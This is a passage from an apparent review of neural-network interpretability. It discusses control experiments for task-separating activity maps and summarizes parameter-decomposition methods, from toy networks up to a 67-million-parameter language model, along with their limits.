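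The most convincing control runs the same search on tasks that should not separate. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli from a version with a delay between the stimuli. The best index was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. The best indices were the same when the second task instead required the network to ignore irrelevant stimuli. The search therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation for every pair of tasks.

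They ran two further controls on the motion and colour networks, where the trained maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009. This is a weak test, because removing a small set of random directions takes away little of any particular signal and so does little harm. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. This control is stricter because it repeats the search, but training on shuffled answers does not steer the search towards directions that the network needs.

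For images, maps trained on random content and style labels gave ratios close to 1. A map trained to separate a digit image's exact content from the digit's category also failed, as it should, because the content determines the category.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the separation, but they don't show that the separated directions are the network's natural parts. Researchers have to choose the two tasks in advance, and another pair might divide the same activity differently. Some maps for images also had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they could greatly magnify tiny differences in the original activity. Separation appeared at many condition numbers, but without lesioning the image models, it is hard to know whether they respond to such small differences.

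### Splitting the weights into components

The maps describe activity, and finding them requires known tasks or matched examples. *Parameter decomposition*, a family of methods introduced in 2025, splits the weights themselves and doesn't require a list of tasks. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components and looks for a set in which each input needs only a few. In the two-neuron example, the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons splits like this:

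$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component carries $a$ and the second carries $b$, although each uses both neurons. Here each weight belongs entirely to one component, as in the masks of Csordás and colleagues, but in general several components can share a weight.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components trained to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output and trains the top few to reproduce that output on their own. It also penalizes complicated components. The researchers tested it on a network that had learned to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function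 couldn't have its own separate group of neurons. The method found a component for each function, though some components were too small and some partly represented a second function.

The method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, including the number of components to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed this by using simpler pieces, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes to another. The program learns to predict how important each piece is for each input, weakens the less important ones by random amounts, and trains the pieces so that the output stays the same. On the same kind of 100-function network, this method also split the neurons' input weights by function. But it kept their output weights as a single block, whereas the earlier method had split them into about 100 components. Bushnaq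 and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice for the number of components to keep. So even in a tiny network, the parts a method finds can depend on its settings.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the pieces to withstand both random combinations of lesions and ones chosen to be harmful. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total, averaging 205 per position in a text. Many had recognizable roles, and those in attention layers typically spanned several of the layer's parallel units, called heads.

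The reconstruction was still rough. With only the pieces that the method gave any importance for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. A short search for harmful lesions changed the predictions fairly little, but a search eight times as long changed them almost completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the models in these demonstrations are 10 to 1,000 times smaller than Google's Gemma 2 models, which researchers have already studied with methods that decompose activity.

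These pieces are not structural clusters, because finding them requires running the network on data. They also don't remove the need for clustering, since one function may use several pieces in different layers. The 2026 paper groups pieces that the network tends to need for the same inputs, much as Shilov and colleagues group neurons, but it rarely uses the groups because most single pieces were already interpretable.
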